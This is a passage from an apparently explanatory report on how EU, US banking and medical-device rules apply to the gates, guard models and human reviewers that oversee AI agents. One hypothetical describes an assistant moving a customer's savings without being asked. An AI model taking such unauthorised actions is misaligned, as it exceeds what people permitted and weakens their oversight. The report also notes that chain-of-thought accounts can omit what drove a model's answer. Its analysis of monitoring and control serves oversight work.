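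The presumption applies only to the duties a standard covers. If the bank follows EN 18286, an authority will presume that the bank has suitable procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its loan assistant. The authority can still find that the gate misses too many violations, because quality management and accuracy are separate duties.

The standards most closely related to what control layers do are still drafts. DIN (2026) held its public consultation on the human-oversight draft until 7 October, and CEN's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May.

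| Duty | Standard | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft |

The delay leaves providers little time. EN 18286 went from adoption to citation in about three months. If the logging standard appears on schedule and takes as long, the Commission will cite it around 1 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems begin. The schedule may slip, since the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The logging and risk-management drafts also rely on each other, so a change to one may require changes to the other.

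The bank should start building the logs and tests that the Act requires before the standards are final, then compare them with each standard when it appears. Complying with a draft standard gives no presumption of conformity.

### Management standards, security controls and guidance

Suppliers of guardrails may advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard. The standard covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to manage its AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

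An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't certify a product's technical performance. A supplier could in principle hold one even if its guard model missed 40% of violations, provided the supplier measured and managed the problem as its procedures required. The certificate also doesn't replace EN 18286. According to the European Commission, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires, so it requested a new standard.

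The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on how to identify AI agents and authorise what they do. If the bank's assistant has its own identity, the payment system can distinguish transfers the assistant proposes from those the customer enters herself, and apply a lower limit to the assistant's. Another project adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents. US federal agencies must apply controls from that catalogue, but its use is voluntary for a private bank unless a contract or another rule requires it.

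*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which six government agencies published in May 2026, is guidance for organisations that adopt agents. It creates no new legal duties, but it may matter after an incident, because a court or business partner could ask why an organisation had ignored public advice.

| Instrument | Who has to follow it | What following it can show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from the dates above | That the system and its operation are lawful under the Act |
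| EN 18286 | Nobody, though following it brings a presumption of conformity | That the provider's quality management meets the Act's requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | That the organisation manages its AI through defined procedures |
| NIST's security controls | US federal agencies, and others by contract or choice | That the operator has selected and applied recognised controls |
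| Six-agency guidance | Nobody | That the operator has considered official advice |

None of these can replace the supplier's test results when a bank is choosing a gate. A certificate may give the bank reason to trust that the supplier ran its tests properly, but the bank still needs the miss rate and false-block rate for rules like its own.

### What is still missing

There is no agreed method for measuring a gate's errors. Yang's results showed that a judge's miss rate can depend heavily on whether referrals to a human count as catches, so two suppliers could publish very different figures for the same product. A useful method would also have to specify how testers choose violations, whether attackers can adapt to the gate, and how to measure the misses that several checks share.

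According to Portail Qualité's July 2026 list, international committees are still developing standards for testing AI, guiding human oversight and evaluating the accuracy of language systems. The European accuracy standard on the same list covers computer vision, so it is of little help to a bank that checks emails and tool calls.

Neither the Act nor the draft risk-management standard limits a gate's error rate. A single limit for every use would make little sense. A gate that misses 1% of violations lets through one a month if 100 reach it, and 1,000 if 100,000 do. A missed violation may mean a badly worded email in one system and a lost home in another. It would be more useful to standardise how error rates are measured first, and leave the limits to regulators who know the particular use.

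Until then, the bank can put its own requirements in the supplier's contract. These should specify the test cases, how to count referrals, the highest acceptable error rates, and which changes require a new test. The written agreement that Article 25 already requires for a high-risk system is a natural place for them.

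## Rules in banking and medicine

US bank supervisors have not set a general limit on a gate's error rate, even though regulators of a single industry know how much harm a missed violation does there. Supervisors examine how a bank manages its risks and let the bank set most of the numbers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, reviews many medical products before they go on sale, so a manufacturer may have to justify its error rates in advance. A medical manufacturer may therefore need permission for a change to its control layer that a bank could often make on its own.

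### What US bank supervisors call a model

On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the guidance that US banks had used since 2011 to manage the risks of their statistical models. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, including those they buy. Validation means checking that a model's method is sound and comparing its estimates with actual outcomes.

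The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. A single control layer can therefore include parts that the guidance covers as models, parts that don't meet the definition, and parts left out because they are generative or agentic AI.

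| Part of the bank's layer | Likely position under the guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code that adds up transfers and enforces the cap | Not a model | It follows a fixed rule |
| Classifier trained on past payments to estimate the chance of fraud | A model within scope | It uses statistics to produce an estimate |
| Language model that judges whether an email reveals personal data | Out of scope | It is generative AI |

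Some parts are harder to classify. A cap of $1,000 for every customer is plainly a deterministic rule, but if the bank calculates each customer's cap from her estimated fraud risk, the rule rests on a statistical theory and the calculation may count as a model. A guard model built on a language model is also ambiguous, because it generates text like a chatbot but the bank uses only the probability it assigns to "unsafe". The definition leaves unclear whether the guard model's technology or its use matters more.

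*Agents Can't Mark Their Own Homework* (2026), a blog post by the software company Cutover, quotes a footnote in SR 26-2 under which a bank's ordinary risk management should still determine the controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the OCC says it won't criticise a bank for not following it. The guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

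The bank would do best to keep one validation file for the whole control layer. The customer suffers the same loss whichever part of the layer lets a bad payment through, and separate files for each part could easily omit violations that several checks all miss.

In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, in force since May 2024, defines models to include methods with qualitative outputs, so a language model that judges an email could count. The regulator also asks banks to consider applying some of the same controls to complex, deterministic rules that materially affect business decisions. The statement is aimed at banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. At such a bank, the cap, the classifier and the judge could more easily come under one set of controls.

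### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework that covers the technologies missing from the April guidance. According to the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework helps examiners, the officials who inspect banks, evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" in their normal business. As Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains, the OCC is following an executive order in using this term for what the law previously called artificial intelligence. The term doesn't imply that a system outperforms people.

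The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk and should adapt their examination to the bank's size and the importance of each use.

An examiner therefore can't issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to address, just because a bank didn't follow one of the framework's suggestions. Under rules that took effect two days before the framework appeared, the OCC needs a violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets certain criteria for financial risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). For example, the examiner can raise the lack of a written purpose statement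 for a bank's assistant in discussion, but has grounds for a formal finding if the assistant's payments break a consumer protection law, because using AI doesn't change the bank's legal duties.

The OCC's main principle is that controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives the agency's example, in which a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. The April guidance might exclude the rule-based agent as deterministic software, so the guidance and the framework together cover a bank's risks better than either alone.

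#### Four illustrative tiers

The framework sorts uses into four tiers based on seven factors. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the factors as the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance. Provenance includes whether the bank built the system or depends on a supplier. The table follows Crowell & Moring's account.

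| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with some autonomy, hard to reverse, high impact | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly under human monitoring, or strongly influences decisions | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
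| 4, low | No customer or financial data, no direct action | General questions from employees |

The rent assistant seems to belong in two tiers. Its transfers resemble the autonomous payments in tier 1, while its messages to customers fit tier 2. Requiring an employee to approve each transfer would reduce the assistant's autonomy but wouldn't make a completed payment reversible, so approval alone is a weak reason to move it to tier 3.

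A tool's name can also be misleading. General coding assistance is in tier 4, but assistance with changes to internal code or access to data is in tier 2. If the bank's engineers use a coding assistant to rewrite the gate's rules, they should treat that use as high-risk.

The tiers don't specify which miss rate the bank should accept. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework has no mandatory scoring formula and assigns no fixed set of controls to a tier. Two banks could put the same assistant in tier 1 and choose very different thresholds, and each would have to defend its choice with its own evidence.

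#### The assistant's controls under the six pillars

The framework arranges 16 components under six pillars. The table combines the components described in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) and National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* with the controls from the bank example. Human review and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars but count once.

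| Pillar | Components | What the control layer contributes | What the bank has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Rules that deny every action not explicitly permitted | A written statement of what the assistant is for |
| Risk | Risk classification | Records of blocked and allowed actions | A judgement about the harm each use could cause |
| Control | Human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | The cap, the revocation check, the email check, narrow passwords and the hand-off to an employee | Legal analysis and reviewers with enough time |
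| Oversight | Governance, performance monitoring, reporting, and human review again | Error rates, alerts and results on planted cases | An executive who answers for the assistant |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, and cybersecurity again | Failing closed and switching to the payment form | A practised plan for recovery and for compensating customers |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, internal audit, vendor risk | Logs that allow the bank to replay a decision | Auditors independent of the team that built the layer |

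The purpose statement is especially useful for writing a gate's policy. The OCC suggests stating boundaries in terms that the bank can test, as Mayer Brown explains. For example, "The assistant may pay up to $1,000 a day to a recipient the customer has confirmed" sets an amount, a period and a condition that the gate can enforce, while "The assistant helps customers with payments" is too vague to enforce. The statement should also cover what the assistant may do alone, what it must escalate and what it must refuse.

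An action outside the approved purpose can count as a control failure even if its result looks reasonable. Suppose the rent assistant, without being asked, moves a customer's savings from an account that earns no interest to a better one. The customer might be pleased, but the gate has let through an action that nobody authorised. The bank therefore has to check its logs against the assistant's permissions, not just against customers' complaints.

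Resilience requires monitoring an agent's actions as well as its servers, because an agent can make harmful payments without any technical fault. National Law Review lists circuit breakers and rate limits among the safeguards that banks should consider. A circuit breaker suspends the agent when some measure crosses a limit. For example, the bank could suspend all transfers if the assistant proposes payments to the same new account for ten customers within an hour. The daily cap wouldn't catch this pattern, because each customer's payment could be well below $1,000.

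The bank's layer also has no control over an agent that a customer brings herself. The OCC counts such outside agents as a source of risk, and Crowell & Moring advises banks to consider how to identify these agents, limit their transactions and revoke their access. If a customer disputes a payment that an agent started, Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, may apply. The fact that she gave the agent access doesn't by itself settle whether she authorised the payment or who bears the loss, so a record of her exact instruction would be more useful than a record that the agent had her password.

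### When approval is only nominal

The framework warns against reducing a human role to "a nominal click". According to National Law Review, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what the system does. An employee who decides on 240 alerts a day might lack the capacity, even with the expertise, information and authority.

The OCC uses the term "human in the loop" for an employee who approves each action in advance, and "human on the loop" for one who supervises the system as it runs. Supervision counts only if the employee has a practical ability to intervene. For example, the bank could hold each transfer for ten minutes so that the employee has time to cancel it.

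The framework sets no minimum for how many bad payments a reviewer must catch. The bank can measure how many its reviewers do catch by planting test cases, and an examiner would have good reason to ask for the result.

By contrast, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has guidance on what the control layer itself does. Its Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework describes how institutions can authorise and record an agent's actions and escalate them for human review, according to The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. The authority's more general guidelines ask institutions to apply controls in proportion to their risks, as the OCC does.

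The article, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, also cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. The bank therefore has a strong financial reason to review fewer actions, but it can't tell from this estimate which reviews are safe to drop.

### When medical software is a device

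In medicine, the first legal step is to decide whether the software is a medical device. Under US law, it can be one if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker's claims and the product's design are evidence of that intention. A hospital assistant that only books appointments is not a device, even if it uses the same language model as an assistant that recommends drugs.

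A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
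4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a company sells hospitals an assistant that reads a patient's record and recommends a dose of a blood thinner. If the assistant gives its recommendation to the physician, names the guideline it used and shows the patient's weight and kidney results, it may meet the conditions. If it sends the patient a message telling her to change her dose, it fails the third condition because she is not a health professional, and the company should expect the FDA to treat that function as a device.

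The fourth condition is difficult for a language model to meet. The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the software's method, the data behind it and its performance in validation. A model's chain of thought is a poor substitute because it can omit what influenced the answer. Quotations from a clinical guideline, checked by code, give the physician something she can verify, though she may not have time to do so in an emergency.

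The same revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This applies to the dosing assistant only when the guideline leaves one suitable choice.

A gate can help keep a product within its intended use, for example by blocking any message that gives a patient an individual dose, but it can't change the product's regulatory status by itself. If the company advertises dosing advice for patients, a filter that sends each message to a physician first may make the product safer, but the advertised purpose is still medical.

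### When the layer belongs to the device

The FDA seems to have no separate category for control layers, so their regulatory status depends on what they do and who relies on them. If a company builds a dose limit into its assistant and relies on it to show that the product is safe, the limit is part of the device's design. The company then has to specify, test and maintain the limit like the rest of the device, and can't treat it as ordinary computer infrastructure just because it runs on another server.

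A general gateway that masks patients' names in all of a hospital's applications probably isn't a medical device, because its supplier has no particular medical purpose for it. If the supplier sells it as a tool that detects dangerous drug doses, that claim suggests a medical purpose.

One product can also combine device and non-device functions. For example, the dosing assistant might also handle billing. The FDA doesn't review the billing function as a device, but it can consider how billing affects the dosing function. If both functions share a guard model and heavy billing traffic delays the dose check, the company has to address the delay.

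### Safer design comes before a gate

Manufacturers manage these risks with ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then chooses controls in this order:

1. Make the design itself safe.
2. Add protective measures to the device or its manufacture.
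3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

For the dosing assistant, a safer design might take the dose from an approved table and let the language model write only the explanation, so the model can't invent a dose. A gate that blocks doses above a limit is a protective measure, so it comes second. A warning to check the patient's kidney function comes third, because it works only if the physician reads and acts on it.

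A manufacturer can still use a gate under the order, but it should first consider whether it can remove the hazard. Many patients need doses that no simple table covers, and the manufacturer may then have good reason to rely on a protective measure. The order matters because adding a guard model to a free-form dosing assistant is often easier than redesigning the assistant.

The manufacturer must verify both that the control is in place and that it works. Suppose the assistant recommends a dangerous dose once in 2,000 cases, the gate misses 5% of these, and the physician overlooks half of those that reach her:

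1/2,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1 in 80,000

A patient would then receive a dangerous dose about once in 80,000 cases. The figure for the physician has to come from doses that passed the gate, since these are likely to be the hardest to recognise. Whether this rate is acceptable depends on how badly such a dose harms patients and how much the assistant helps them.

ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to look for risks that a control introduces. The gate may delay treatment if it blocks correct doses for patients with unusual conditions. The risk file therefore needs the false-block rate as well as the miss rate, preferably for each group of patients who might need an unusual dose.

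### Separating the parts of medical software

IEC 62304 is the standard for how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. As amended in 2015, it has three safety classes. Software is in class A if its failure can't lead to an unacceptable risk, class B if a failure could lead to an unacceptable risk of non-serious injury, and class C if that risk is of death or serious injury. Higher classes require more documentation and testing.

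When choosing the class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, so it can't argue that the language model is usually right. It may count protections outside the software system, such as independent hardware, a separate software system or a clinical procedure.

The assistant's safety class therefore depends partly on whether the gate belongs to the same software system. If it does, the gate can't lower that system's class. If the gate is an independent system that reliably stops dangerous doses, the assistant's failure may no longer cause an unacceptable risk, and the assistant's class may fall. The gate itself would belong in class C, since its failure could let a fatal dose through.

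The manufacturer can also classify parts within one system separately if it explains how it keeps them apart. The part that calculates a dose could be in class C and the part that sets the screen colours in class A. The manufacturer can use separate processors or any other method that prevents one part from harming the other. It would need a convincing explanation for two functions that share memory in one program, or for a dose gate that reads its limits from a file the assistant can edit.

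A general-purpose language model hosted by an outside supplier would normally count as "software of unknown provenance" under IEC 62304, which uses the term for components that were not developed for a medical device or that lack adequate development records. The device manufacturer has to state what it needs the component to do and evaluate the effect of each change to it. Evaluating changes is hard if the supplier can replace the model without notice.

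### Changes approved in advance

Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A later change needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under 2017 FDA guidance, manufacturers consider, among other things, whether a software change creates or modifies a control for a hazard that could cause significant harm. Changing the threshold for blocking dangerous doses closely fits that description.

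A predetermined change control plan can avoid the repeated submission. Congress gave the FDA the power to approve such plans in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer includes the plan in its submission for the device. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan. The plan has three parts:

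- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for the data, any retraining, the tests and the release of an update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks

For the dosing assistant, the plan might let the company set the threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 after each new version of the guard model. The company would choose the threshold using one set of cases and test it on another. It could release the update only if the upper bound on the miss rate was below 6% and the false-block rate was below 3%.

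| Change to the layer | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Reset a threshold within a stated range | Yes, with a test and limits defined in advance |
| Replace the guard model with a newer version that has the same role | Possibly, if the plan describes the replacement and its tests specifically |
| Add "any future improvement" to the checks | No, because the change is too vague to assess |
| Remove the physician's review and advise patients directly | No, because this changes the intended use |
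| Accept whichever model version the supplier happens to run | No, because the manufacturer hasn't tested each version before release |

If a new guard model fails the plan's false-block test, the company can't raise the permitted false-block rate to 4% and release the model as a planned change. Changing the plan itself generally requires another FDA review.

#### How the European Union differs

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent to the US exclusion for software whose recommendations a physician can review. Software that analyses a patient's data for a medical purpose can be a device even if the physician sees every source. If it informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment, it falls into at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, and into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

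From class IIa upwards, the assessment must involve a notified body, which is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. Depending on the device and the type of certificate, the manufacturer may need the notified body's approval for a change that could affect safety or performance. Like ISO 14971, the regulation puts safe design before protective measures and warnings. A US change control plan has no legal force in the EU, although the EU AI Act separately allows for changes that a provider assessed in advance.

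### A new model version in both sectors

Suppose one supplier provides both the judge that checks the bank's emails and the guard that checks the medical assistant's doses. The supplier releases a new version and will withdraw the old one in 60 days. For simplicity, assume that both customers measure the same error rates.

| Version and threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.5 | 5% | 2% |
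| New version, 0.5 | 12% | 0.5% |
| New version, 0.3 | 4% | 1.5% |

If the customers kept the old threshold, misses would more than double. The update could still look like an improvement, because employees and physicians would see far fewer false alarms and nobody sees the misses. At the bank, where 100 of 100,000 emails a month are forbidden, the judge would miss 12 instead of 5. At the hospital, the rate of dangerous doses would rise from 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 33,000. A threshold of 0.3 improves both error rates, but each customer has to confirm this with its own cases.

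#### What the bank does

The bank first has to learn about the release. According to National Law Review, the OCC encourages banks to consider several points in their contracts, including advance notice of material model changes. Another National Law Review article recommends an AI-specific addendum to vendor contracts that also covers incident reports and audit rights. If the supplier gives no notice, the bank can still detect the change by checking the model name on each response.

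The bank's staff then test the new version and reset the threshold. For a tier 1 or tier 2 use, someone other than the developer should check the result. Steptoe notes that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with model updates or prompts, so the bank has to keep measuring after release.

If the bank also replaces its fraud classifier, the April guidance on validation, SR 26-2, applies to the classifier. The banking newsletter Open Banker interprets SR 26-2 as allowing a bank to replace a quickly deteriorating model with a new one that has had a minimum validation and conditional approval. That interpretation concerns machine-learning models within the guidance's scope, so the bank can't simply cite it for the language-model judge. It could still take the same approach with the judge, for example by lowering the cap and sending more emails to employees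 until the tests are complete.

Neither OCC document requires the bank to ask the agency's permission for the new threshold. The executive responsible for the assistant can approve it under the bank's own procedures. The bank records the version, the tests, the old and new thresholds and the executive's reasons, and updates its inventory of AI systems. Another law or a contract may require the bank to notify customers, partners or authorities.

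#### What the medical manufacturer does

The dosing assistant's manufacturer is responsible for the tests, even though another company made the guard model. The manufacturer has to update the risk file, check whether the lower threshold delays treatment for any group of patients, and retest the gate's separation from the assistant if the connection between them has changed. Hospitals can test the update on their own cases, but their tests don't replace the manufacturer's.

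If the company has the change control plan described above, it follows the plan's protocol. Suppose the new version misses 40 of 1,000 dangerous doses at a threshold of 0.3. The measured miss rate is 4%, and the 95% upper bound is a little over 5%, so the update meets the 6% limit. Its false-block rate of 1.5% passes too. The company can release the update without a new submission, keeping the evidence and informing hospitals as the plan requires. At a threshold of 0.5, the update would fail, and the plan would not permit its release.

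Without such a plan, the company has to decide whether the change needs a new 510(k). It probably does, because the gate controls a potentially fatal hazard. If the company concludes otherwise, it has to document why. If the assistant is not a device, the FDA requires no submission, and the hospital's own rules on clinical software become more important.

| Task | US national bank | US device manufacturer with a suitable plan | US device manufacturer without one |
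|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The bank, with an independent check for high-risk uses | The manufacturer, using the authorised protocol | The manufacturer |
| Document | Inventory, test results and internal approval | Risk file and evidence that the update met the plan | Risk file and the reasons for submitting or not submitting |
| Notify | Anyone whom another law or a contract requires it to notify | Users, as the plan specifies | Users, with updated instructions if these change |
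| Seek outside approval | Not under the OCC's guidance or framework | Not for this change | FDA clearance, if the change needs a new 510(k) |

The 60 days may cause more trouble than the new threshold. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time it waits for the company to answer questions. Even if the company applied on the day of the announcement, it could lose the old model a month before it had permission to use the new one. Hospitals would then have to calculate doses without the assistant. The bank has a milder problem because it can send customers to the ordinary payment form while it finishes its tests.

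Both should therefore negotiate longer support before they depend on a hosted model. The manufacturer could instead run a guard model with published weights on its own servers, where no supplier can withdraw it. The manufacturer would then have to secure and maintain the model, but could choose when to change it.
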